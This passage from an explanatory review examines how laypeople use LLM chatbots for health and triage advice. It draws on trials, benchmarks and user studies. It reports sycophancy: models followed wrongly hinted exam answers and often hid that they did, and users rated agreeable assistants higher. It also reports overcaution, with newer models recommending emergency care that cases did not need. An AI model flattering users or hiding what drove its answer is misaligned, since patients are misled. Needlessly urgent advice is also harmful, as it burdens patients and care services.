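The message also includes a guess at the cause, so the model may answer only the narrower question of how to treat food poisoning. Hua and colleagues point out that patients often ask only about what they plan to do, such as whether they can sleep, drink, massage a sore leg or wait. A model can answer such a question correctly and still miss the problem. For example, massage may be fine for a strained calf but not for one with a blood clot. Models also don't reliably correct a user's mistaken assumptions. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhu and colleagues that leading models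 corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half the time.

Hua and colleagues sent the vomiting message to ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant) in July 2026. The reply listed the symptoms of food poisoning, recommended small sips of fluid and bland food, and listed reasons to seek urgent care. It ended with four questions. One was about age and major medical conditions, which might have revealed the diabetes. Another was about what the patient had eaten, which makes sense only if the patient's guess of food poisoning is right. Someone grading the reply as an answer about food poisoning might well approve of it, but a patient too ill to read to the end would have left with advice for the wrong illness.

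### Why clinicians take a history

A doctor would normally take a history, which means asking this patient questions before giving any advice. The patient can't do this alone because it requires knowing which illnesses cause vomiting and which facts would tell them apart. A question is worth asking if the answer could change the advice. Yesterday's dinner would change little here, but a skipped insulin dose would turn a case for home care into a possible emergency.

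In 1975, Hampton and colleagues measured how much a patient's history contributes to diagnosis. Hua and colleagues report that doctors in the study diagnosed 80 new outpatients after reading the referral letter and taking a history. In 66 cases (83%), this first diagnosis matched the one they accepted after examinations and tests. The figure might be lower for patients who have not yet seen a doctor, because these patients came with a referral letter.

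Medical exam questions already supply the relevant facts, so a model can score highly on MedQA without showing that it knows what to ask. *Beyond MedQA* (2025), a survey of clinical decision-making tasks for LLMs, says that a doctor at a first appointment must also avoid pointless questions and tests.

### Advice before questions

Hua and colleagues tested how models respond when a user first contacts them. They wrote four cases that each open with a vague message and become more worrying over the next few. One was the vomiting patient. The others were a 60-year-old man with upper abdominal pain who planned to drink alcohol and go to sleep, a 25-year-old with stabbing chest pain, and someone with a swollen calf after a long ride who planned to massage it and go to work.

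On 28 July 2026, they ran each of the four cases once with each of three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6). They then repeated all 12 conversations with a short instruction placed before the patient's first message. The model had to start by asking the few questions most likely to change the urgency, and only then give advice. It also had to correct risky plans, recommend a suitable level of care, and write a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. The instruction contained no facts about the cases.

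The patient's messages in these conversations followed a script, so the important facts came out whether or not the model asked for them. The researchers therefore ran 12 more conversations, on the vomiting and calf cases, in which another model played the patient and answered only what it was asked.

| Observation (models from July 2026) | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
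| First reply asked at least three questions about urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| First reply to the vomiting patient asked about chronic illness or medication | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Model corrected an unsafe plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Conversation included a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Diabetes came out when the patient answered only what the model asked | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

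Without the instruction, models often asked questions but gave advice in the same message. At least five of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice and also asked three or more questions. In the chest pain case, however, all three models began with emergency warnings and asked questions. A model's default level of caution may depend on how alarming the first message sounds, which is a poor guide when the patient doesn't realize anything serious is wrong.

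The models had the necessary medical knowledge. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin or the swollen calf, all of them recognized the danger and recommended more urgent care. The only unsafe plan that went uncorrected was one that OpenAI's model misunderstood. The man with abdominal pain wrote that he was going "to drink and sleep", and the model took this to mean water and encouraged small sips.

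### Why the instruction did not reveal the diabetes

The instruction changed when the models asked questions but did not reliably change what they asked about. With the instruction, all three models questioned the vomiting patient first, but none asked specifically about diabetes or insulin in its first reply. When the patient answered only what the model asked, the diabetes did not come up until a scripted message mentioned the skipped insulin.

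The wording of the instruction may be part of the reason. As Hua and colleagues summarize it, the instruction lists age, location, severity, timing, how the symptoms are changing and danger signs as things to ask about, but not chronic illness. The models may also have chosen questions to fit the explanation they already favored. In the calf case, the long ride came out in all six conversations, with or without the instruction, perhaps because asking about travel is standard when a clot is possible. Vomiting has many more causes, and the patient in that case had already suggested a harmless one.

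Instructing the model to ask every vomiting patient about diabetes would probably have worked here, but it wouldn't help the next patient if the deciding fact were a pregnancy or a recent operation. The general skill is identifying which of hundreds of possible facts would change the advice for a particular person.

The study is very small. The 12 conversations in each condition come from only four cases, each run once per model, and a difference between one in three and none in three can't show whether the instruction made the diabetes harder or easier to discover. The researchers chose cases where a mild opening hid a serious risk and included no truly minor complaints, for which immediate self-care advice might be right. They also scored the transcripts themselves, knowing which ones had the instruction. The results show that three models from 2026 can fail in this way and that a few sentences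 of instruction can change the order of their replies, but not how often either happens in ordinary use.

### When the facts arrive one at a time

Even if a model eventually gets all the facts, it may use them less well than if it had received them together. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this by splitting 600 benchmark tasks into pieces. The tasks included programming, elementary mathematics, writing database queries and summarizing documents.

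In one of the problems, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the conversation version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The numbers follow in later messages, each with at most one new piece of information. A model given only the 20 and the 60 could reasonably calculate three hours. But eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that has already answered must then detect the error and redo the calculation.

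Researchers split tasks into pieces and had GPT-4o-mini play the user, choosing which piece to reveal next. Across more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores were on average 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces than when the model received the original task at once. Rewording the tasks explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces together as a list.

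The models' consistency fell more than their ability. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared a model's best results (the 90th percentile) with its worst (the 10th). The best results fell by 16%, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled. They trace this mainly to early answers, in which a model fills in missing details with assumptions and proposes a solution. It then relies too much on that solution when new facts arrive. In the vomiting case, a model could assume food poisoning.

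Laban and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to simulate users, and real users behave differently. The researchers believe they probably underestimate the loss, because the simulated user always revealed enough to solve the task and never went off topic. But many people put most of what they know in one message, which should make the task easier for the model. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task into just two messages still made the results much less reliable.

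Newer models still have the problem, though to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with these models and found an average loss of 33%. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the test with five models, in which GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16, and the older GPT-4o lost 19. Grok scored highest when it received the whole task at once, but Luna lost the least in conversation, so the benchmark score didn't show which model's performance would drop least when information arrived gradually.

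Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The average gain across all tasks was only about 3 points. Earlier replies therefore do harm in some conversations and help in others, though some answers would have changed simply because the model tried again.

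Letting a chatbot look things up doesn't remove the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models that searched a collection of documents before each reply. When questions were split across messages, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average, even though the search used all of the user's messages so far. With some search methods, most of the loss occurred because conversational wording led the search to different documents. But even when the search found every relevant document for both the split and the complete question, answers in the conversation scored nearly 12 points lower. One model, Gemma-4-31B, lost less than a point on average, so a large loss isn't inevitable.

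The medical evidence suggests the same, but less clearly. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the next, while GPT-4o's score fell from 58.2 to 50.2. But follow-up questions may be harder. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models the same task in both forms.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the cause is models misreading what users want, not a lack of ability. It proposes having a second model rewrite the user's messages as one explicit request, which reduced the loss considerably. Laban and colleagues found a smaller benefit from repeating the facts. On four of their tasks, GPT-4o scored 59 when information came in pieces, 77 when a final message repeated everything,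 and 93 when it received the original task all at once. A user whose conversation has gone wrong would therefore probably do better to start a new chat with all the facts in the first message than to send another correction.

### Tone, typing errors and irrelevant details

Patients also differ in how they write, and this can affect a model's advice even when the medical facts stay the same. A 2025 MIT study added typing errors, extra spaces and dramatic or informal language to patients' messages (Zewe, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*). Yun and colleagues report that such changes altered treatment recommendations by 7–9% on average. According to HealthDay (2025), the models became more likely to advise patients to manage their condition themselves, and the changes affected advice to women more often.

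In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this sensitivity with that of doctors. They had GPT-4o rewrite medical cases to sound more emotional or colloquial, to sound more uncertain, or to change or remove the patient's gender. Ten physicians and five models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell by about 10 points on the emotional or colloquial versions.

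Some rewrites may have changed the medical content by accident, for instance by making pain sound worse. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and that of a small DeepSeek model by 14.2, while the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may be less affected by rewriting.

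Most of these models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the cases often made this worse. In the 2025 study, by contrast, messier messages led to more advice to stay at home. The two studies changed the text in different ways, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But a developer can't correct for tone by making a model generally more cautious or less so.

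Irrelevant facts can also mislead a model. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) describes a test that added distracting statements to medical licensing questions, such as a remark about an unrelated health condition or a medical word used in an everyday sense. Accuracy fell by up to 17.9%. A patient who doesn't know which facts matter therefore can't solve the problem by telling the chatbot everything, though with newer models, leaving out a decisive fact may well be a greater risk than including irrelevant ones.

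Users' opinions can have a similar effect. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o performed fairly well with missing information, but its accuracy dropped when the prompt firmly stated someone's wrong opinion. Hua and colleagues also cite evidence that ChatGPT's health service gives less urgent advice in borderline cases when relatives play down the symptoms.

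Yun and colleagues isolated the effect of a question's framing by keeping the evidence fixed. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked both whether a treatment worked and whether it did not work. The conclusion about the evidence was the same in 72.0% of pairs. But when they asked the positive question twice in identical words, the conclusion was the same only 76.2% of the time. Changing the framing therefore added about 4 percentage points to the 24% disagreement found with identical wording. People who get different advice than a friend did may blame their wording when the difference is mostly chance.

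Current models are much more consistent on easy questions, but not perfectly so. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. Part of this drop is expected because small error rates compound. Four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Errors also compound over the steps of a conversation.

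These results are weaker evidence about typed questions on health or law. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were on visual tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and the researchers built the test from questions that at least one recent model had got wrong.

### What asking costs

Developers could make chatbots ask for missing facts, and people seem to accept being asked. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which a total of 163 participants discussed their own health questions with an LLM. Participants valued being asked for details, even when this delayed the answer by several messages. In a randomized comparison, they rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. But these ratings don't show that the advice was more accurate, and study participants are less likely to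 quit the conversation than someone at home who feels sick.

Asking questions before giving advice helps less if users leave before the chatbot answers. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice to 50% of users if it answers at once, and to 70% of those who stay if it first asks three rounds of questions. If 10% of the remaining users leave at each round, 73% will stay to the end (0.9³), and about 51% of the original users will get the right advice (0.73 × 0.70), almost the same as if the chatbot had answered at once. If only 2% leave at each round, about 66% will get the right advice. None of these studies measured how many ordinary users leave when a chatbot asks questions first, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth.

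The harm from leaving a conversation early also depends on who leaves. A person with a mild cold loses little by giving up, but a patient with ketoacidosis may stop replying because of exhaustion or confusion. A chatbot could reduce this risk by first asking the one or two questions most likely to reveal an emergency and briefly explaining when to seek care without finishing the conversation. Hua and colleagues accept that such limited advice can be reasonable before the patient has answered. They object to advice that makes a harmless explanation seem settled, such as a list of bland foods for someone who hasn't yet mentioned their insulin.

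## Why do people miss or misuse a correct answer?

A model can suggest the right answer and the user can still end up with the wrong one. The user has to notice the answer, believe it and prefer it to the alternatives. When GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in the Oxford trial, people adopted one at most 53% of the time. Every participant had a different conversation, so it is hard to separate weak suggestions from poor use of good ones. Researchers in Berlin avoided this problem by showing people prewritten advice.

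### The Berlin trial

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 600 adults in Germany in March 2024. Each participant read one of 27 cases and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. A random half then saw advice on the case from ChatGPT, and the rest saw advice from Ada, a symptom-checker app that uses a description of symptoms to suggest possible causes and a level of care. Participants then chose again. The researchers had entered the cases themselves, so no participant could leave out a symptom or phrase a question badly.

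Accuracy rose by 11 points with Ada and stayed flat with ChatGPT.

| Right level of care | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 64% | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| Seeing a doctor | 83% | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| Self-care | 13% | 37% | 16% | 8% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

The total number of correct answers barely changed after people read ChatGPT's advice because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The percentages work out to five more people getting emergency cases right, three more getting doctor-visit cases right, and ten fewer getting self-care cases right. Only 22 people in each group had an emergency case, so chance could explain the improvement there. It can't easily explain the changes in self-care cases, where Ada's advice improved people's answers and ChatGPT's made them worse.

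The study had no group that reconsidered the case without advice, so some of the improvement with Ada could come from taking a second look. But the ChatGPT group also took a second look and did not improve.

### How good the advice was

ChatGPT's users may have ignored good advice, or the advice may have been no better than their own judgement. Kopka and colleagues don't report how often ChatGPT's advice was right, but other tests of the same cases suggest the advice was weak.

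In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) tested five LLMs from 2023, including GPT-4, on 45 posts from an online forum where people describe their symptoms and ask doctors for advice. The models were right 67.6% of the time. Thirty of the 45 patients needed to see a doctor without urgency, so a tool that always said "see a doctor" would have scored 66.7%. The models came close to doing that. They were right in 95% of the cases that needed a doctor but in 6% of those that needed only self-care.

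The Berlin trial used 27 of the 45 cases. Judging by its results, about 11 were self-care cases, 14 needed a doctor and two were emergencies. If ChatGPT performed on each type as the five models had, its advice was right about 56% of the time. Participants had scored 54.8% before seeing that advice, so copying it every time would hardly have improved their scores. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), so following its advice could have helped participants much more.

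This is only an estimate, because the five models had to pick one of three labels, whereas ChatGPT in the trial answered an open question. The selection of cases may also matter. In *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, Kopka and Feufel (2024) shortened the set by keeping the cases that best predicted overall performance, which they could do for laypeople and symptom checkers but not for LLMs. All five models had failed to solve the same nine of the 45 cases. Still, weak advice explains the flat result at least as well as distrust does. The Ada group is better evidence of how people use good advice, and its members scored about 6 points below the app.

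The same pattern appears in the group's systematic review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), which combined 19 studies of decisions about where to seek care. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for individual symptom checkers, from 57.8% to 76.0% for LLMs, and from 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople's average results. The averages for each type of case differ more than these ranges suggest.

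| Right level of care | Symptom checkers | LLMs (up to GPT-4) | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Seeing a doctor, not urgent | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

Laypeople in these studies often sought care they didn't need. The LLMs recommended unneeded care even more often, so they could not correct this mistake. Seventeen of the 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias, mostly because they used invented and unusually clear cases. Participants in the Oxford trial tended to choose too little care, so which error is more common probably depends on the cases.

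Newer models have only partly overcome this weakness. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (2026), Kopka and Feufel gave the same 45 cases to ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. With a plain prompt, the models were right 63.3% of the time overall and 13.4% on self-care cases.

### Several possibilities in no clear order

Kopka, Wang and colleagues also interviewed 24 people, who used ChatGPT or Ada themselves while thinking aloud. One had been fairly sure the symptoms weren't urgent, then felt confused when ChatGPT listed the most serious explanations first. Another decided to see a doctor very quickly because there were so many possible diagnoses. Ada showed how many people with similar symptoms had each condition, such as 4 in 100, and one user said this made it easy to settle on the most likely one. ChatGPT users wished they had such figures.

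The main trial's results fit this account. Of the 50 people who changed their answer after reading ChatGPT's advice, 39 chose more urgent care, while 48 of the 80 who changed theirs after reading Ada's chose less urgent care. But they may have been following each tool's recommendation, and the trial can't distinguish that from confusion. The interviewees were also friends, relatives and acquaintances of the researchers, so their comments help explain what can happen, but not how often.

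When a chatbot mixes relevant conditions with irrelevant ones, as the models in the Oxford study did, a user can believe everything it wrote and still pick the wrong condition. Choosing the more urgent option when in doubt is often sensible, since an unnecessary appointment usually does less harm than a missed emergency. But an unnecessarily urgent choice still counts as an error in a trial, and it adds to the number of patients waiting for care.

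### Trust that doesn't follow correctness

Users could cope with an unreliable model if they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested whether 301 US adults could do this. Participants saw a question with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability each model assigned to its own answer (its internal confidence), which chatbot users don't see.

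They used a measure called AUC, which can be written as

AUC = P(confidence in a random right answer > confidence in a random wrong answer)

On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly telling correct answers from incorrect ones scores 1, the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal confidence thus contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

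When participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model was right 52% of the time. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. The models usually scored well above 39%, so participants tended to overrule them on questions where they were more likely to be wrong, but didn't know enough to find a better answer.

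Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated the models, but their choice of questions probably exaggerates this. They deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right only about half the time. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot would reasonably expect better. The AUC result is harder to dismiss because it depends on whether people trust right answers more than wrong ones, regardless of how much they trust the model overall.

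Laypeople may also struggle to tell a better model from a worse one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies to 30 real medical questions from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without knowing which model wrote each one. The physicians clearly distinguished between the models, giving GPT-5 the highest scores for accuracy, completeness and advice on urgency, and rating its replies the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and about equally.

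However, the physicians and laypeople answered different questions. The laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the replies were, and replies can be equally easy to understand but differ in accuracy. There were also only ten lay raters, mostly young and well educated, which is too few to represent the public. Still, the comparison suggests that lay ratings can miss medically important differences. With GPT-5, laypeople even tended to find replies harder to understand when physicians found them more accurate and complete.

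Many people don't check a chatbot's answers against other sources either. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people for *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot for health information, about 48% had followed its advice and 19% had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. Some chatbot users may not have checked the advice because they had already decided to ignore it.

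### Length and confident wording

People who can't judge an answer by its content may judge it by its style. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations (a median of 115 words for long ones and 34 for short ones) and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference that chance could explain.

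Participants did understand those phrases. They were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began with "I am sure". Such wording would be useful if it matched the model's accuracy, but often it doesn't. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. The models were underconfident on the easiest tasks and most overconfident on hard ones, where a layperson most needs a warning.

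*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that, across several languages, participants relied on confidently phrased answers about 65% of the time. The researchers multiplied this rate by how often each model was overconfident to estimate the risk of people relying on a confident mistake. The estimated risk was nearly 10% even for GPT-4o, the most accurate model tested.

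In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, participants took concise, directive advice as a sign of competence because it resembled how their doctors spoke. They found a chatbot less credible when it offered options or invited them to take part in the decision. Developers who make a chatbot more open about uncertainty may therefore lose some users' trust, even though its advice is more honest.

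*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. An explanation also may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Afolabi and colleagues had models quote the parts of a medical exam question that supported each step of their reasoning, then hid these parts one at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could lose one and still reason correctly. Still, the result gives users little reason to treat a sensible explanation as proof that the answer is correct.

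### Users' beliefs and models that agree with them

People also compare advice with what they already think. In the Berlin interviews, those who had experienced similar symptoms tended to decide as they had before, and readily accepted advice that fitted their experience. In the main trial, 83% of people kept their first answer after seeing ChatGPT's advice and 73% after seeing Ada's. Many had been right to begin with or had read advice that agreed with them, so not all of them were being stubborn. Participants in the Indian study judged advice by the treatments they had received in the past. Several thought a consultation without a prescription had little value, so they could see a correct recommendation to take nothing as a failure to help.

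Users can overlook a correct answer when they already expect a different one. Someone convinced that a headache comes from stress may notice "tension headache" in a reply and skim over the warning below it. People with no opinion are more likely to follow the model, as participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study did on difficult exam questions.

The model can make this worse by agreeing with the user's mistake, a tendency called sycophancy. Afolabi and colleagues gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, and the models scored 86% to 92%. When the researchers added a hint that named a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but still usually followed it.

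A user who has suggested the answer learns very little when such a model agrees. By Bayes' rule, agreement should change the user's confidence according to

odds after = odds before × P(model agrees | user is right) / P(model agrees | user is wrong)

GPT-5 agreed with every correct hint and 74% of wrong ones, so its agreement should raise the odds that a user's suggested answer is right by a factor of only 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. A user who was 50% sure should become about 57% sure. Many would probably become much surer than that, because the reply looks like an independent opinion. If the user had asked without suggesting an answer, GPT-5 would have been right 92% of the time.

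The test overstates how readily models follow a user's suggested answer in most conversations. A hint that states "the correct answer is option B" looks like reliable information about the exam, whereas "could this be food poisoning?" is clearly a guess. Models probably follow guesses less often, but a user still learns more by describing the symptoms before offering a guess.

Users may not reward a model for disagreeing with them. In user studies for *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with an ordinary assistant or with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The ordinary assistant's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version. People exchanged about as many messages with the objective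 version as with the others, so they did not avoid it. But a company that trains or selects models by user ratings could easily end up with one that agrees too much.

### Physicians make the same mistakes

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether expertise is enough for people to use good advice and reject bad advice. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each answer, they saw the answer of CORA, a system that uses Llama 4 Scout and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Nobody had told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

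The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Average accuracy doesn't show these harmful changes, so Chanda and colleagues measured the two behaviours separately. Physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their right answer 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong.

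The physicians failed to use good advice (under-reliance) and followed bad advice (over-reliance), each in a little over a third of the cases where it was possible. Both rates depended strongly on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
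| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Citations that seemed convincing helped the physicians accept good advice, but the physicians also resisted bad advice far less when its citations seemed convincing. Some cited passages were about the right disease or drug but did not establish that the answer was correct. A layperson would probably find it even harder to tell whether a relevant passage supports the answer.

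These figures don't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. The physicians rated the cited passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer persuasive and then judged them generously. The second row of the table also rests on only 48 decisions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, however, reports that showing sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Both findings can be true if sources help when readers can see that they don't support a wrong answer, and do harm when they only appear to support it.

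The study had no comparison group of physicians who reconsidered each question without CORA, so some of the corrections may not be due to CORA's advice. The physicians also didn't treat real patients. But the study is recent, and it shows that expertise doesn't remove over-reliance, since its participants knew far more about the subject than ordinary chatbot users do.

### Why reducing one error can increase the other

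It might seem that users need only trust chatbots less, or more. The effect of either change depends on who is right when they disagree:

Change in accuracy = P(person wrong, advice right) × share who adopt it − P(person right, advice wrong) × share who give in

In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physician was wrong and CORA right in 171 of 736 decisions (23.2%), and the reverse was true in 48 (6.5%). Physicians corrected their answer in 64.3% of the first group, which added about 14.9 percentage points to their accuracy. They abandoned their right answer in 35.4% of the second group, which removed about 2.3 points. The actual gain was slightly smaller than the 12.6-point difference because physicians also abandoned six right answers that CORA had agreed with.

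Suppose a stern warning made the physicians 20 points less likely to adopt CORA's answer in either situation. Their accuracy would fall by about 3.3 points, because they would lose 4.6 points by rejecting good advice and gain only 1.3 by rejecting bad advice. More patients would get the wrong diagnosis even though the warning had worked as intended. A more persuasive presentation would raise average accuracy, but it would also lead physicians to abandon more right answers.

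The balance changes if the advice is worse, the user knows more, or some mistakes matter more than others. A warning that affected both situations equally would still be worthwhile here if following a wrong answer were more than about 3.6 times as harmful as missing a correction (171 / 48). That could be true when a chatbot dismisses an emergency as a migraine, but probably not when its advice leads to an unnecessary appointment.

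Helping users tell good advice from bad would reduce both errors, since they could trust the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. To estimate the effect of matching each explanation's wording to the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the two already matched. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own final answers were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. A person with a worrying symptom who doubts the model's answer can call a doctor, but the experiment did not include that option.

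## Do better models, training or interfaces close the gap?

In the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues tested 2024 models with untrained users and a plain chat window. A product launched today could have a stronger model that asks more questions, users with years of practice, and an interface that guides them through an interview. If old models, inexperience and poor design caused most of the gap, it may soon close by itself. Researchers have tested each of these explanations, but rarely with members of the public making their own decisions.

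### Newer models

No published trial appears to have measured whether the public makes better health decisions with a model newer than GPT-4o, and nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with current models. In the closest study, novices used models from 2025, but for biology tasks.

Better evidence may come from a randomized trial by Google Research and Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Google Research announced the trial in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, and its later post, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, describes it as ongoing.

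Tests of models alone can at least show whether the advice is improving. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on the 45 symptom-forum cases that the Berlin group had used before. Each model assessed every case ten times, choosing between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's appointment and self-care. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. It was already available when testing began in January 2025, and no later model beat it.

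GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, tested in January 2026, made 217 mistakes in 450 answers, so it was right only about 52% of the time. A tool that always recommended an ordinary appointment would have been right more often. All but one of the mistakes recommended more urgent care than the case needed. Only 130 of the answers concerned self-care cases, so at least 86 of the mistakes must have been recommendations to go to an emergency department when the person needed an ordinary appointment.

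GPT-5.2 may know at least as much medicine as o1-mini and still score lower, because OpenAI may have made its newer models more cautious, and caution adds little to the score on a test where only two of the 45 cases are emergencies. More cautious advice could help people who tend to choose too little care, as the Oxford participants did, but not people who already seek care they don't need.

Kopka and colleagues found that taking the least urgent of a model's ten answers to each case raised accuracy by 4 points on average. For o4-mini-high, the best model on self-care cases, accuracy on those cases rose from 48% to 77%. But this method is risky if the model sometimes misses an emergency, and the two emergency cases tested are too few to show how often that would happen.

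### Students and doctors

Using a model has helped people with medical training a great deal in some trials and not at all in others. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, randomly assigned 68 German students to diagnose three written cases of joint and autoimmune disease with or without GPT-4o. Both groups could use ordinary sources, mainly Google and medical websites. The students with GPT-4o put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, and the others did so in 32.4%. GPT-4o's own first suggestions were right 71.6% of the time, which is six fewer right answers out of 102 than the students who used it, a difference that could be chance.

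GPT-4o was also one of the models in the Oxford trial, so a better model can't explain the difference in results. These students had much less to do. The researchers gave them a starting prompt, told them to enter the complete case, and had them repeat the step if they left anything out. The students therefore didn't have to select facts or phrase a question, which is where many conversations in the Oxford trial went wrong. A patient at home can't follow the same instructions, because nobody has written up the case.

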